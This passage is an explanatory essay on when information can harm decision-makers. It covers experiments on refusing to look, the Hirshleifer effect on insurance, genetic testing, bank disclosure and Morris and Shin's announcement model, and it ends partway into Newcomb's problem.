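These quarrels also explain why A didn't earn less when B refused to look. A demanded less in that case but was much more likely to get it. Together the players earned 92 of the 100 points when B visibly refused and 77 when B looked. Poulsen and Roos had assumed that an equal split was the obvious outcome, and almost nine in ten players on each side did ask for exactly 50 when B couldn't see A's demand.

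The B players learned partly from their own results. The more a player had earned in earlier rounds by not looking, the more likely they were to refuse again. In the versions where looking was the right choice, most players looked from the start, so refusing was the choice that took practice, as it meant giving up a habit that works nearly everywhere else.

People don't always learn this so quickly with practice. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two competing firms could each set output early or wait. Producing early was better whatever the other firm did, yet many players waited, and the share who did so fell only slowly. They may have learned more slowly because they also had to work out how output translates into profit, whereas a demand for 50 points out of 100 is easy to understand.

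### Two games, and a partner who knows what you know

In both of these experiments, one side chose whether to look and the other side responded. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, gave both players the choice. Each pair saw two games and knew they would play one of them. Each player then chose whether to learn, for free, which one it was, and the experimenters told the partner this choice before play began. Osborne's venture has a similar form, with one table of payoffs for each state.

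Kandel and colleagues set up three environments. In one, the players' interests coincided in both games; in another, they conflicted in both; and in the third, they coincided in one game and conflicted in the other. People who simply dislike information, or don't care about it, should refuse it about equally often in all three, while a strategic player should refuse it only where refusal improves the partner's response. Kandel and colleagues report that the tendency to refuse matched the predictions for rational players, and that participants recognised that forgoing information could lead the partner to play more cooperatively.

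### Bidders who want to know too much

In an earlier experiment, people seemed to understand less well the harm that information can do. Jamison and Karlan (2005), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, had 246 students in Durban, South Africa, bid against each other in pairs. Each bidder had a value for the item, and the higher bidder earned their value minus their bid. Under one set of rules bidders knew both values, and under the other they knew only their own.

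The two values were always equal or close together, so shared knowledge should hurt both bidders. Suppose the item is worth 80 to each of them and both know it. If one bids 70, the other does better to bid 71, and so on until both bid 80 and neither makes a profit. A bidder who doesn't know the rival's value will bid below 80 in the hope of a profit, and so will the rival.

Over the first eight rounds, bidders who didn't know their rival's value bid 2.93 rand less on average and earned 1.179 rand more per round, about 15 US cents at the time. Both differences are highly significant, although the extra profit was only about 1.5% of the average bid. Jamison and Karlan then explained both sets of rules and asked the students which they would prefer for another eight rounds. Of the 246 students, 116 chose to have both values revealed. Most said they felt strongly about their choice.

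In the second stage, with new partners, the bidders without information earned slightly less than those with it, but the difference was not significant. Jamison and Karlan suggest that many of them were no longer really ignorant, because they had seen both values in the first stage, learned that the two were always close, and so kept bidding high when they could no longer see them. Consistent with this, students who began without information did better in the second stage under either set of rules.

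This experiment differs slightly from the others because a student who chose the rules with more information also informed the rival. If that was a mistake, it was a failure to see how the rival would use the information. It was not a mistake for every kind of bidder. Jamison and Karlan note that shared information can help bidders who dislike risk, and that its harm depends on the values tending to be close, which students who had seen only their own values could not know.

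Their own explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds one doesn't know. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. They might pay for information just to remove the uncertainty. In a survey of 169 students at Northwestern University, 80% of the 30 who consistently avoided the unknown urn preferred the auction with both values revealed, compared with 64% of the rest. This difference is consistent with the explanation but accounts for few of the choices. Roughly 113 people asked for the information, and only about five fewer would have done so if the 30 had chosen like everyone else.

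Jamison and Karlan (2008) repeated the auction at Berkeley with a more careful design. Before bidding, students chose between the rules and named a price for their preference, which they paid if they got the rules they wanted and received if they didn't. They met a new rival in each of ten rounds. Bidders without information averaged $8.04 and those with it averaged $5.91, but 72 of the 105 students had still asked for the information despite having to price their preference. Ambiguity-averse students were again more likely to want it, but the correlation was only 0.23, so ambiguity aversion still accounted for only a small part of the preference.

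A referee proposed telling the students that bidders with information earn less on average and letting them choose again, to distinguish a taste for information from a misunderstanding. If they then switched, ambiguity aversion would probably not have been the reason for their first choice. Jamison and Karlan left this test for later work.

### Money and practice

None of these experiments varied the amount of money while keeping the game the same, so they can't show whether people would choose better if more were at stake. In Durban, the average winnings of $5.50 were more than a third of a student's typical daily wage, and about half of the students still chose the less profitable rules.

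There is better evidence on what people learn with practice. In Copenhagen, visibly refusing to look earned player B almost 50% more than looking did, and most players found this out within 15 rounds. In Durban, the advantage was small enough for luck to hide it. Of the 107 students who played under both sets of rules, 45 happened to earn more when both values were known, and 73% of them said afterwards that they preferred those rules. Of the 62 who earned more without the information, 68% preferred to go without. Both groups learned from experience in the same way, but luck misled the 45 about which rules usually earn more.

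## How can public information destroy insurance?

Shared information hurt the bidders in Durban because they were competing, but news can also harm people who have no rivals. Public information is news whose content reaches everyone at once. If it reveals which risks will come true before people have bought insurance, they can no longer buy any. No insurer will cover a house that everyone knows will burn down, and no owner will pay to insure one that everyone knows won't. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer (1971), who analysed it in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*.

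### Two farmers

Risk-averse people would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble. In expected utility theory, this happens when each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. Utility equal to the square root of wealth has this property. The first 100 units of grain raise utility from 0 to 10, and the next 100 add only about 4.

Suppose two farmers each have utility equal to the square root of the grain they end up with. The coming season is equally likely to be wet or dry. The hill farmer reaps 160 units if it is wet and 40 if it is dry. The valley farmer, whose land floods, reaps 40 if it is wet and 160 if it is dry.

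Before the season starts, the two farmers can trade claims to each other's harvests. A wet claim gives its holder one unit of grain if the season is wet and nothing if it is dry, and a dry claim does the reverse. The hill farmer starts with 160 wet claims and 40 dry ones. The total harvest is 200 in either season and the seasons are equally likely, so one wet claim trades for one dry claim. The hill farmer swaps 60 wet claims for 60 dry ones, and each farmer then has 100 units in either season, for a utility of 10.

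Now suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster announces the weather before they trade. If the season will be wet, dry claims are worthless. The valley farmer would like more wet claims but has nothing the hill farmer wants in exchange, so they don't trade and end up with 160 and 40. If the season will be dry, their positions are reversed.

Before the announcement, each farmer therefore has an even chance of 160 or 40 units. The expected utility is (√160 + √40)/2, which is about 9.49, or √90. Each farmer values the gamble the same as a certain 90 units, and so would give up as much as 10 units to keep the forecaster quiet. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, quotes the economist Marshall as saying that people in this position can afford to pay "to suppress the news or to delay its arrival".

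The announcement takes away the farmers' chance to remove the risk, though the amount of grain is the same and each farmer still gets 100 units on average. One of them will be glad of the announcement afterwards, having 160 units instead of 100, but neither can tell beforehand which one. The news does them no harm if they have already swapped claims when the forecaster speaks.

### Why the farmers can't ignore the news

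Good's theorem doesn't apply to the farmers because, once they have the information, they can no longer act as they would have without it. Their best act without the forecast is to swap 60 claims for 60, and nobody will agree to that swap after the forecaster has spoken.

Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, build a general theory of such cases. Blackwell compared experiments for a decision-maker whose options stay the same whatever the result, but Sulganik and Zilcha let the options depend on both the result and the source of information, as happens when news changes prices and therefore what people can afford. In another of their examples, a manager learns about her firm's prospects and insider-trading law then restricts what she can trade, and ignoring the information does not bring back the options it removed.

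They show that information can do harm even if it adds to the options available after every result. We can retell their abstract example as a story about insurance. Floods and droughts are equally likely. Without news, an insurer sells only flood cover on some days and only drought cover on others, and either kind pays out half the time. With perfect news, the insurer sells drought cover when a flood is certain and flood cover when a drought is certain, along with another policy that never pays. The customer has more policies to choose from every day, but none will pay out.

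Sulganik and Zilcha also prove that more information is never harmful under one condition. When a vague report is a scrambled version of a precise one, anything a person could do after the vague report must still be possible after every precise report that might have produced it. The farmers' market fails this condition because the farmers can make the even swap after no news, but not after either "wet" or "dry".

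The farmers therefore have a causal reason to refuse the announcement. It does not affect the weather, but it stops them from trading a dry claim for a wet one. If wet weather is announced, a dry claim becomes worthless, and if dry weather is announced, no number of wet claims will buy one. If we treat the other farmer's willingness to trade as part of the state of the world, act-state independence fails again, and causal and evidential decision theory agree, as they did about Column.

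The price would collapse once all the farmers heard the news, because nobody gives up grain for a claim they know is worthless. This would happen without bargaining or threats, even with thousands of farmers of each kind, when no single farmer could influence the price or would have any reason to try.

Once a forecast is public in such a market, a farmer gains nothing by refusing to hear it, just as leaving Schelling's letter unopened is useless. The others have heard the forecast, so he faces the new prices either way. To insure himself, he has to prevent the announcement or trade before it.

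Without a market in claims, the announcement would do no harm, because the farmers would face a gamble worth 90 whether or not it was made. Sulganik and Zilcha report a similar contrast from their earlier work on people who don't know how long they will live and want to leave something to their heirs. More information can make these people worse off if they can buy life insurance, but it always benefits them if they can't.

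### A forecast that only one farmer hears

The same farmer would gain from hearing the forecast in secret. Suppose there are 1,000 farmers of each kind and one hill farmer learns the weather before trading opens. He is too small to move the price, so wet and dry claims still trade one for one. If he learns that it will be wet, he swaps his 40 dry claims for wet ones. If he learns that it will be dry, he swaps his 160 wet claims for dry ones. Either way, he ends up with 200 units of grain. Secret news doubles his grain from a guaranteed 100 to a guaranteed 200, whereas a public announcement reduces the value of his position to 90.

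His extra 100 units come from the other 1,999 farmers, who lose about 0.05 units each on average.

A less reliable forecast does less harm when everyone hears it and brings a smaller gain when only one farmer does. Suppose everyone hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If it is "wet", a wet claim costs four times as much as a dry one. At those prices, the hill farmer can exchange his claims for a certain 136 units (0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 40). If the forecast is "dry", he can get only 64. He can still insure against a wrong forecast, but not against which forecast he will hear. An even chance of 136 or 64 is worth a certain 96.6 units to him, which is 3.4 less than he would have without the forecast. If he alone hears it, he can bet heavily on it at the old prices, which is worth a certain 136 units to him.

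| Accuracy of the forecast | Value to a farmer if everyone hears it | Value if only he hears it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 99.6 | 104 |
| 80% | 96.6 | 136 |
| 90% | 93.9 | 164 |
| 100% | 90 | 200 |

Unlike a weak tip in Osborne's venture, a weak forecast does some harm here. Any forecast that is more than 50% accurate moves the price and so exposes the farmers to some risk, although the harm is very small when accuracy is close to 50%.

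The secret forecast is valuable only if the other farmers keep trading as before. Suppose there are only two farmers, and the valley farmer sees the hill farmer read a perfect forecast but doesn't see it himself. The hill farmer will now offer a wet or dry claim only if he knows it is worthless. The valley farmer should therefore refuse any swap, which leaves both with the gamble worth 90. Insurance can disappear when one farmer is known to have read the forecast, even if its contents stay private.

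An informed trader can hide more easily in a large market, but not always for long. Hirshleifer and Riley (1992), in *The economics of emergent public information*, note that private news almost always tends to become public. Sometimes its holder sells it, and sometimes others infer it from the holder's actions.

### Hirshleifer's model

Hirshleifer's paper was about whether people spend too much or too little on acquiring knowledge. He distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowledge of something that everyone will eventually see, like next year's weather, so its only advantage is being early. Discovery uncovers a fact that will stay hidden unless somebody looks for it, like a physical law or the millionth digit of π.

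He begins with foreknowledge in a world of pure exchange, where people can trade corn but can't produce or store it. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year everyone will have 200 units if state *a* occurs, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 units if state *b* occurs. Each person's expected utility is

> ln(corn now) + 0.6 ln(corn next year in *a*) + 0.4 ln(corn next year in *b*),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which also implies risk aversion. With no news, this comes to 9.5370.

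Everyone in this model is identical, so no one has a reason to trade, and prices settle where everyone is content to keep what they have. With this utility function, the price of a claim, in units of present corn, is the probability of its state times the ratio of corn now to corn in that state. A claim on corn in *a* therefore costs 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3, and a claim on corn in *b* costs 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5. State *b* is less likely, but a claim on it costs more because corn is scarcer in that state.

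Suppose one person privately learns which state will occur. If it is *a*, he sells his 80 claims on *b*, which only he knows to be worthless, for 40 units of present corn and uses the corn to buy 133.3 more claims on *a*. If it is *b*, he sells his 200 claims on *a* for 60 units and buys 120 more claims on *b*. Before he learns the state, his expected utility from this plan is 10.2100. Having 40% more corn at every date and in every state would raise his expected utility by the same amount.

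He can do even better by speculating. If he learns that *a* will occur, he puts his entire wealth, including the value of the corn he would otherwise eat now, into claims on *a*. When he then makes the news public, the price of these claims rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This raises his wealth from 200 to 333.3, and he sells some of the claims to buy present corn. If he learns that *b* will occur, the same strategy raises his wealth to 500. His expected utility is now 10.8830, equivalent to having 96% more corn.

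Finally, suppose that everyone learns the state at the same time. If it is *a*, claims on *a* rise to 0.5 and claims on *b* fall to zero. If it is *b*, claims on *b* rise to 1.25 and claims on *a* fall to zero. Either way, everyone still wants to sell the same claims and nobody wants to buy them, so they all consume what they started with. Their expected utility is the same as it was without the news.

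| Who learns the state | Corn now | Corn next year if *a* | Corn next year if *b* | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who rearranges his future corn | 100 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who also speculates | 166.7 if *a*, 250 if *b* | 333.3 | 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |

Hirshleifer concludes that the community shouldn't pay anything for the information, although each member would pay a lot to be the only one who had it. The information is useless to them as a group because they can no longer change what they planted. If they could, it would help them choose better. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call that benefit the "Blackwell effect" and contrast it with the Hirshleifer effect.

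The announcement does no harm here either, unlike in the farmers' case. People can insure one another only if they face different risks, and Hirshleifer's identical traders all have a good year or a bad year together. They therefore had no insurance to lose.

### Paying for silence

Later in the paper, Hirshleifer considers news that comes out before any trading. An announcement of state *a* enriches people who hold an unusually large number of claims on *a*, but they can't be sure in advance that the news won't be *b*. The prospect of an announcement therefore adds a risk about who will be rich to the existing risk about the harvest. He says risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state before trading.

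Hirshleifer gives no figures for this case, but we can adapt his example. Everyone still starts with 100 units of corn. Next year, half the people will have 300 units in state *a* and 20 in state *b*, while the other half will have 100 and 140. The averages are still 200 and 80, so the prices remain 0.3 and 0.5, and everyone's wealth is again 200. If people trade before any news arrives, each gets 200 in *a* and 80 in *b*, with an expected utility of 9.5370, as before.

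If the state becomes public before the two groups trade, the first has an expected utility of 9.4287 and the second has 9.4465. To prevent the announcement, people in the first group would give up 5.3% of all their corn, now and later, and people in the second would give up 4.4%. Both groups lose even though the announcement doesn't shrink the harvests.

An economist who looked only at averages would miss this loss. The average person in the adapted example has the same corn as one of Hirshleifer's identical traders, and so would appear indifferent to the announcement. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proves a general version of this for markets in which total demand is the same as if one imaginary person, the "representative agent", owned all the wealth. In these markets, better information makes every real person worse off, while the representative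 agent is indifferent. Hatchondo reports that Schlee also finds that better information typically hurts everyone when the total harvest is certain, as it is for the two farmers, or when some people are indifferent to risk.

Hatchondo credits the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze with first noticing that information could have a negative value, and Hirshleifer with formalising the argument in a model of a whole economy. In a review of Drèze's *Essays on Economic Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Dionne (1987) traces one chapter to a text that Drèze published in French in 1960. The chapter describes cases in which information has a negative value, which Drèze calls a paradox in its title. In another chapter, he builds a theory of choice on the assumption that information never has a negative value, so the exceptions mattered to his own work.

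### Why people pay for news that helps nobody

The preference for silence applies to public news that comes before trading. Hirshleifer worried mainly about the opposite problem, that the profit from private news encourages people to spend too much on getting it. In pure exchange, one trader's gain from foreknowledge is a loss to the others, so money spent on getting it is wasted from the community's point of view. He compares this spending to mining gold for use as money, since a larger stock of gold only raises prices.

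The informed trader could also sell the news. This might bring in far more than trading on it, because the profit would no longer depend on how much corn the trader owned. But the seller would have to convince buyers that the news is genuine, and anybody can claim to know the future. Column had the reverse problem, because she could not prove that she didn't know something.

Hirshleifer argues that discovery creates the same incentive. Suppose that cheap fusion power would become feasible if someone could make an alloy with an extremely high melting point. Whether such an alloy is possible will not become known on its own, so traders have to consider both the chance that it is possible and the chance that someone will make it in time. A researcher who makes it can, before telling anyone, buy assets that cheap power will make more valuable. Hirshleifer applies this to Eli Whitney, who patented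 the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, largely without success, to protect the patent. Whitney was the first to know about an invention that would change the price of cotton and the value of the land that grew it, but he apparently made nothing from that knowledge.

An inventor's speculative profit may be larger or smaller than the invention's social value. Hirshleifer therefore thought that the case for patents was weaker than economists had supposed, but he did not conclude that inventors needed no protection. Some people propose subsidies for gathering information in financial markets, and others propose taxes on trading, but Pavan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the welfare effects of such policies remained largely unexplored.

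People may also pay for public news if they disagree about what it will be. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race, which he treats as research to find the fastest horse. Suppose the race costs $100 to run and the knowledge is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure that his horse is the fastest expects to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But several owners may each be sure of this about their own horses, and although most of them must be wrong, together they can easily cover the cost. Hirshleifer thought that this willingness to pay for news was probably stronger than the wish to suppress it.

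## When does early news do more good than harm?

The two farmers lost by hearing the weather forecast because it came before they had swapped claims and too late to change what they planted. If the timing is different, early news can be harmless or even welcome.

### News that people can act on

Suppose the forecast comes before planting. A valley farmer who knows the season will be wet can plant a crop that survives flooding but would fail in a dry year, and a hill farmer who knows it will be dry can plant one that survives drought but would fail in a wet year. Neither would risk these crops without the forecast. The forecast still ends insurance, but whichever farmer has the bad season now harvests more than the usual 40 units.

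How much more does he need? With full insurance and no forecast, each farmer has 100 units for certain. With the forecast, he has an even chance of 160 units or the improved bad harvest, and this is just as good when the bad harvest is about 54. If the farmers could have swapped only some of their claims, they have less insurance to lose, and a smaller improvement is enough:

| Claims each farmer can swap if there is no forecast | Value of his position without the forecast | Bad harvest above which he gains from the forecast |
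|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 95.8 | 48 |
| 40 | 99.0 | 52.6 |
| 60 | 100 | 54 |

*The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from 2021, models both effects in a whole economy. Public news helps people insure themselves by letting them react better to shocks, but it also weakens the insurance they get from one another, as it did for the farmers. When the market's insurance is better than self-insurance, public news does society more harm than good, even if it is free and precise. For farmers who can trade freely, the forecast therefore does harm unless it raises the bad harvest above 54. The paper adds that markets provide too little insurance even without the news, because people overlook the benefits their trades bring to the rest of the economy.

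The first row of the table matches a result that Hatchondo credits to Eckwert and Zilcha. In their model of a production economy, information about risks that nobody can trade always has positive value.

### Trading before the news

If the farmers swap their claims before the forecast, they lose nothing by hearing it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for Information to have Social Value*, Hakansson, Kunkel and Ohlson (1982) studied when public news helps people who exchange goods but don't produce any. They concluded that the case for public information was much stronger than earlier work had suggested.

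Smith explains the reasoning in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*. If people can trade claims on every possible outcome before the news arrives, and they agree on how likely each report is and what it would mean, they trade until no further swap would benefit both sides. The news then changes everyone's probabilities in the same way, so it gives them no new reason to trade.

After the swap, each farmer holds 100 wet claims and 100 dry ones. If a forecast then makes wet weather 80% likely, both farmers value a wet claim at four dry ones, so there is no price at which one would want to buy and the other to sell.

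Prior trading therefore removes the harm, but the news brings a benefit only if it leads people to trade again. According to Hatchondo's summary of Hakansson and colleagues, this can happen if the earlier market left some gains from trade unused, or if people end up disagreeing enough after the news. Gains from disagreement are questionable because the traders, like Hirshleifer's racehorse owners, can't all be right. Smith calls it a philosophical question whether a regulator should count them.

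People can trade ahead of news only if they know it is coming. Since 1994 the US Federal Reserve has normally announced changes in interest rates on dates fixed in advance, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates early. Hatchondo cites a study by Banerjee and Seccia, who found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures the day before scheduled meetings but no such increase before the two surprise cuts. They concluded that the surprises might have done harm by giving people no chance to protect themselves. Whether they did depends on how much of the usual trading was for protection rather than speculation.

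Smith gives two reasons why prior trading often falls short. First, some investors arrive late, such as people who have only just started earning. If company accounts revealed all future profits, these people would find no risk left to share by the time they had money to invest. Second, markets don't offer a claim on every outcome. The economist Jerry Green analysed a model in which people can trade futures with delivery guaranteed whatever happens, and found that better information is generally not an economic improvement in that model.

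### News that people would dig up anyway

If a company doesn't publish a fact, investors may pay to discover it privately. Smith explains a 1985 model by the economist Douglas Diamond in which this private spending makes disclosure more attractive. Each trader in the model can buy a private signal about a company's shares. They all pay for much the same knowledge, which the company could have published once at little cost. Traders with good signals also buy more shares than they would hold if they were only spreading risk. As in Hirshleifer's model, their profits come from other traders, so everyone would be better off if nobody could buy private signals.

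A sufficiently precise public report removes the temptation. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Let s be the precision of the private signal, c its cost, and r the trader's risk tolerance, which is also an amount of money and is larger for people who mind risk less. Diamond showed that nobody buys the signal if the public report has a precision of

> s / (e^(2c/r) − 1).

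The cheaper a private signal is, the more a company must reveal to keep traders from acquiring it. If the signal costs 35% of a trader's risk tolerance, the company's report need only be about as precise as the signal, but at 5% it must be about 9.5 times as precise.

But a precise report also resolves risks that traders haven't yet shared, so the Hirshleifer effect returns. Which effect is larger depends on the details of the market. Smith notes that a binding ban on private information gathering, with no disclosure, would be best.

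Better information has another benefit in Hatchondo's own model. Poor people there would benefit from selling risky shares to richer people, who mind the risk less. But a person who has become poor infers that many others have too, so he takes a low share price as a sign of forced selling rather than bad prospects, and holds on to shares he should sell. More precise information about the shares reduces this misunderstanding, and the resulting improvement in risk sharing can outweigh the harm from the Hirshleifer effect.

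### Genetic tests and insurance

A genetic test can reveal a risk before someone has insured against it. Suppose a woman has $100,000 and may get a disease that would cost her $80,000. She has a 50% chance of carrying a gene that raises her risk. Carriers fall ill 75% of the time and other people 25% of the time. Her utility, like the farmers', is the square root of her wealth.

Competing insurers charge each customer her expected cost. If she hasn't taken a test, full cover costs $40,000 and leaves her with $60,000 for certain. If she takes a free test and insurers see the result, she pays either $60,000 or $20,000 and is left with $40,000 or $80,000. That gamble is worth only $58,300 to her. Economists call the danger of moving into a more expensive group "classification risk".

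Whether she should refuse the test depends on what insurers can observe. In *Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets*, Doherty and Thistle (1996) showed that being informed has a non-negative private value only if insurers can't tell who is informed. In *Genetic Information*, Barigozzi and Henriet (2008) extended the analysis to diseases for which early detection helps and compared several kinds of regulation.

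Suppose first that customers must disclose any test they have taken, but insurers can't require one. The woman should refuse the test unless the result would help her look after her health. If screening is worth its cost only to people who know they are carriers, it has to save them an average of more than about $2,900 each, net of its own cost, to make up for the classification risk. If it saves them $8,000, the test raises the value of her position from $60,000 to $63,000, so she should take it.

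A law might instead let insurers see that she has taken a test but keep the result private. Barigozzi and Henriet find that if customers may show their results, the same people refuse testing as under a duty to disclose. Non-carriers will show theirs to get the lower premium, so insurers will conclude that anyone who has taken a test and shows nothing is a carrier.

If insurers can't see whether she has taken a test, she can't benefit from refusing it. Suppose they went on charging $40,000 to everyone who shows no result. She could take the test secretly, then show a good result and pay $20,000, or hide a bad one and pay $40,000. That would be worth $69,600 to her. But insurers would lose money on carriers who hide their results, so they raise the premium for showing no result to $60,000. Like Column, she can't prove that she hasn't looked, so she has to take the test for any chance of a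 lower premium. Everyone takes it, and if no precaution helps, each person's position falls to $58,300.

The strictest rule also forbids insurers to use results that customers volunteer. Everyone still takes the test, and insurers sort them by offering a choice of policies. Carriers buy full cover for $60,000. Non-carriers get a lower rate, but only on a policy too small to tempt carriers, which in this example covers $8,500 of the $80,000 loss.

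| What insurers may observe or use | Who refuses the test | Value of an untested person's prospects if no precaution helps |
|---|---|---|
| They see all results | Everyone, unless early detection is useful enough | $60,000 |
| They see who has taken a test, and customers may show results | The same people | $60,000 |
| They see neither, but customers may show results | Nobody | $58,300 |
| They see neither and may not use results | Nobody | $56,500 |

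Barigozzi and Henriet conclude that a duty to disclose is never worse than the other rules and that the strictest rule is the worst, although most countries seemed to be moving towards it in 2008. They judge the rules from the position of people who don't yet know whether they are carriers. Any known carriers who preferred a ban in the hope that other customers would subsidise them would get no subsidy in this model, because insurers would still charge them $60,000. They would get one if everyone had to buy the same policy at the same price.

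Another solution is to insure against the result before taking the test. Barigozzi and Henriet discuss a 1994 proposal by the economist Alexander Tabarrok for compulsory "genetic insurance". In the example, this would cost $40,000 and pay out $60,000 to a carrier or $20,000 to anyone else, which is just enough to buy full health cover. The woman would keep $60,000 whatever the test showed. If screening saved carriers $8,000, the policy would cost less and she would keep $64,000, more than under any of the four rules. Doctors and laboratories could not legally test anyone who hadn't bought the policy, because people who already knew their results would otherwise buy it only if they were carriers. Friedman likewise points out in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off* that an insurer can charge the average customer's price for insurance against a bad heart if it knows that the customer hasn't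 taken the test.

### Insurance or dread?

Some people refuse free genetic tests. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had breast or ovarian cancer linked to the gene BRCA1. Of those interviewed, 57% declined a free test, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. Quaid and Morris reported similar behaviour among people offered a free test for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting.

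These refusals are weak evidence for the insurance explanation. No treatment could prevent Huntington's, so the theory predicts that people will refuse the test wherever insurers can see the result. But someone who simply dreads the answer would refuse it too. BRCA1 carriers, by contrast, can be screened more often, so a person who declines that test gives up something useful. Even so, a list of reasons doesn't show how many people would have accepted the test if it hadn't put their insurance at risk.

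A better test would compare places or periods with different insurance rules. If people refuse information in order to protect their insurance, refusals should fall when insurers lose access to the results. Refusals caused by dread should stay much the same.

In Britain, a moratorium stopped insurers from using genetic test results for most policies. Insurance Times reported that insurers could consider Huntington's results only for life cover above £500,000, critical illness cover above £300,000 or income protection paying more than £30,000. About 3% of policies were that large, and insurers couldn't require anyone to take a test. A person who understood these rules and wanted a policy below these limits had little reason to refuse the test to protect their insurance.

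The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bans the use of genetic information in underwriting health insurance. Dani argues in *Insurtech e tutela della persona nel trattamento dei dati genetici* that insurers in the European Union may not lawfully require people to disclose genetic data, based partly on the recent regulation on the European Health Data Space. This is a legal scholar's interpretation, not a court's decision.

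### Should banks reveal which assets are bad?

There is a similar argument for secrecy in banking. Suppose a saver holds a bond backed by a bank's loans. Nine in ten of these bonds are worth $120 at maturity and the rest are worth $20, but nobody knows which are which. If the saver needs cash early, she can sell her bond for its average value of $110. If the bank publishes the state of each bond's loans before she sells, she will get either $120 or $20. With the same utility function as before, that gamble is worth only about $106 to her.

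The objection to secrecy is that it lets careless banks borrow as cheaply as careful ones. Morris and Shin (2002) mention in *Social Value of Public Information* that bank regulators made disclosure one of the three "pillars" of their proposed new capital rules so that investors could discipline banks. In the example, the saver gains from disclosure if the prospect of publication makes the bank lend carefully enough to reduce the share of bad bonds from 10% to less than about 7.2%. Ordonez and Gaballo (2017) describe the same trade-off in an earlier version of *The Two Faces of Information*. Information improves investment when someone creates an asset, but it lowers the asset's value to an owner who may have to sell it early.

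A bank can avoid some of this conflict by publishing the share of its bonds that are bad without identifying them. Investors would then pay only $90 for a bond from a bank where 30% are bad, but a saver at the careful bank could still sell hers for $110.

Secrecy also fails if buyers can investigate cheaply. At a price of $110, a buyer gains $9 on average by secretly investigating a bond and refusing it if it is bad. If investigating costs less than $9, buyers will do it, and savers with bad bonds will lose the protection that secrecy was supposed to give them. Sellers may investigate too, and buyers who fear this may not trade at all.

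### When people rely too much on an announcement

Morris and Shin's own argument against public information rests on people's desire to act alike, not on insurance. In their model, each person wants to choose an action that fits an unknown fact, such as the state of the economy, but also wants to stay close to what everyone else does. Staying close to others brings no overall gain, because one person's success at it is another's loss, so the group's welfare depends only on how well people's actions fit the fact.

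Everyone hears the same public announcement and also has a private estimate, and both contain errors. Because everyone has heard the announcement, it also helps each person predict what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Any error in it then pushes them all in the same direction.

Let α be the precision of the announcement, β the precision of each private estimate, and r, between 0 and 1, the strength of the wish to match others. People give the announcement a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)), whereas accuracy alone would justify α/(α + β). The average squared distance between their actions and the truth is

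> (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

With r = 0.75 and β = 16, the results are:

| Precision of the announcement | Weight that accuracy justifies | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.063 |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 0.080 |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 0.083 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 0.078 |
| 8 | 33% | 67% | 0.063 |
| 16 | 50% | 80% | 0.043 |

Here, a vague announcement is worse than none, but one more than half as precise as the private estimates is better. Morris and Shin show that extra precision does harm only when r is above 0.5 and β/α is greater than 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)). This threshold is lowest at r = 0.75, where it equals 8, so making an announcement more precise can do harm only if each person's private estimate is more than eight times as precise as the announcement. If people have no private information, a more precise announcement always helps.

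Making the announcement much more precise would therefore help here, but buying insurance in advance, the farmers' remedy, wouldn't. For farmers who haven't yet traded, a perfect forecast is the worst kind. Waiting for better data can also help. Morris and Shin give the example of Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because of concern that errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile.

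In financial markets, people can also rely too much on their private information. Pavan and colleagues (2026) analyse traders who state in advance how much they will buy at each price. When a trader acts on private information, the price becomes more informative for everyone else. He ignores this benefit, which tends to make him use his information too little. But the errors in his information also move the price and shift assets to the wrong traders, and ignoring this harm tends to make him use his information too much. The tendency towards overuse is stronger when traders plan to buy less at higher prices, and the tendency towards underuse is stronger when they plan to buy more.

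Pavan and colleagues distinguish this problem from the loss of insurance that Hirshleifer described, and it needs a different remedy. They find that a simple tax on transactions performs poorly and can leave people worse off than no tax. A tax that also depends on the total volume of trade can make both information gathering and trading efficient, even if regulators can't verify who has gathered information.

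## How does evidential refusal of information differ?

Information would have hurt Column and the farmers by changing what other people did. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) may turn down free information even when nobody will react to its looking, because looking would be evidence of something bad that is already settled, as it was for the bettor with the hidden unease. Most examples of this kind are variants of a single puzzle.

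### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left the box empty if he expected her to two-box. Suppose his forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

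| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
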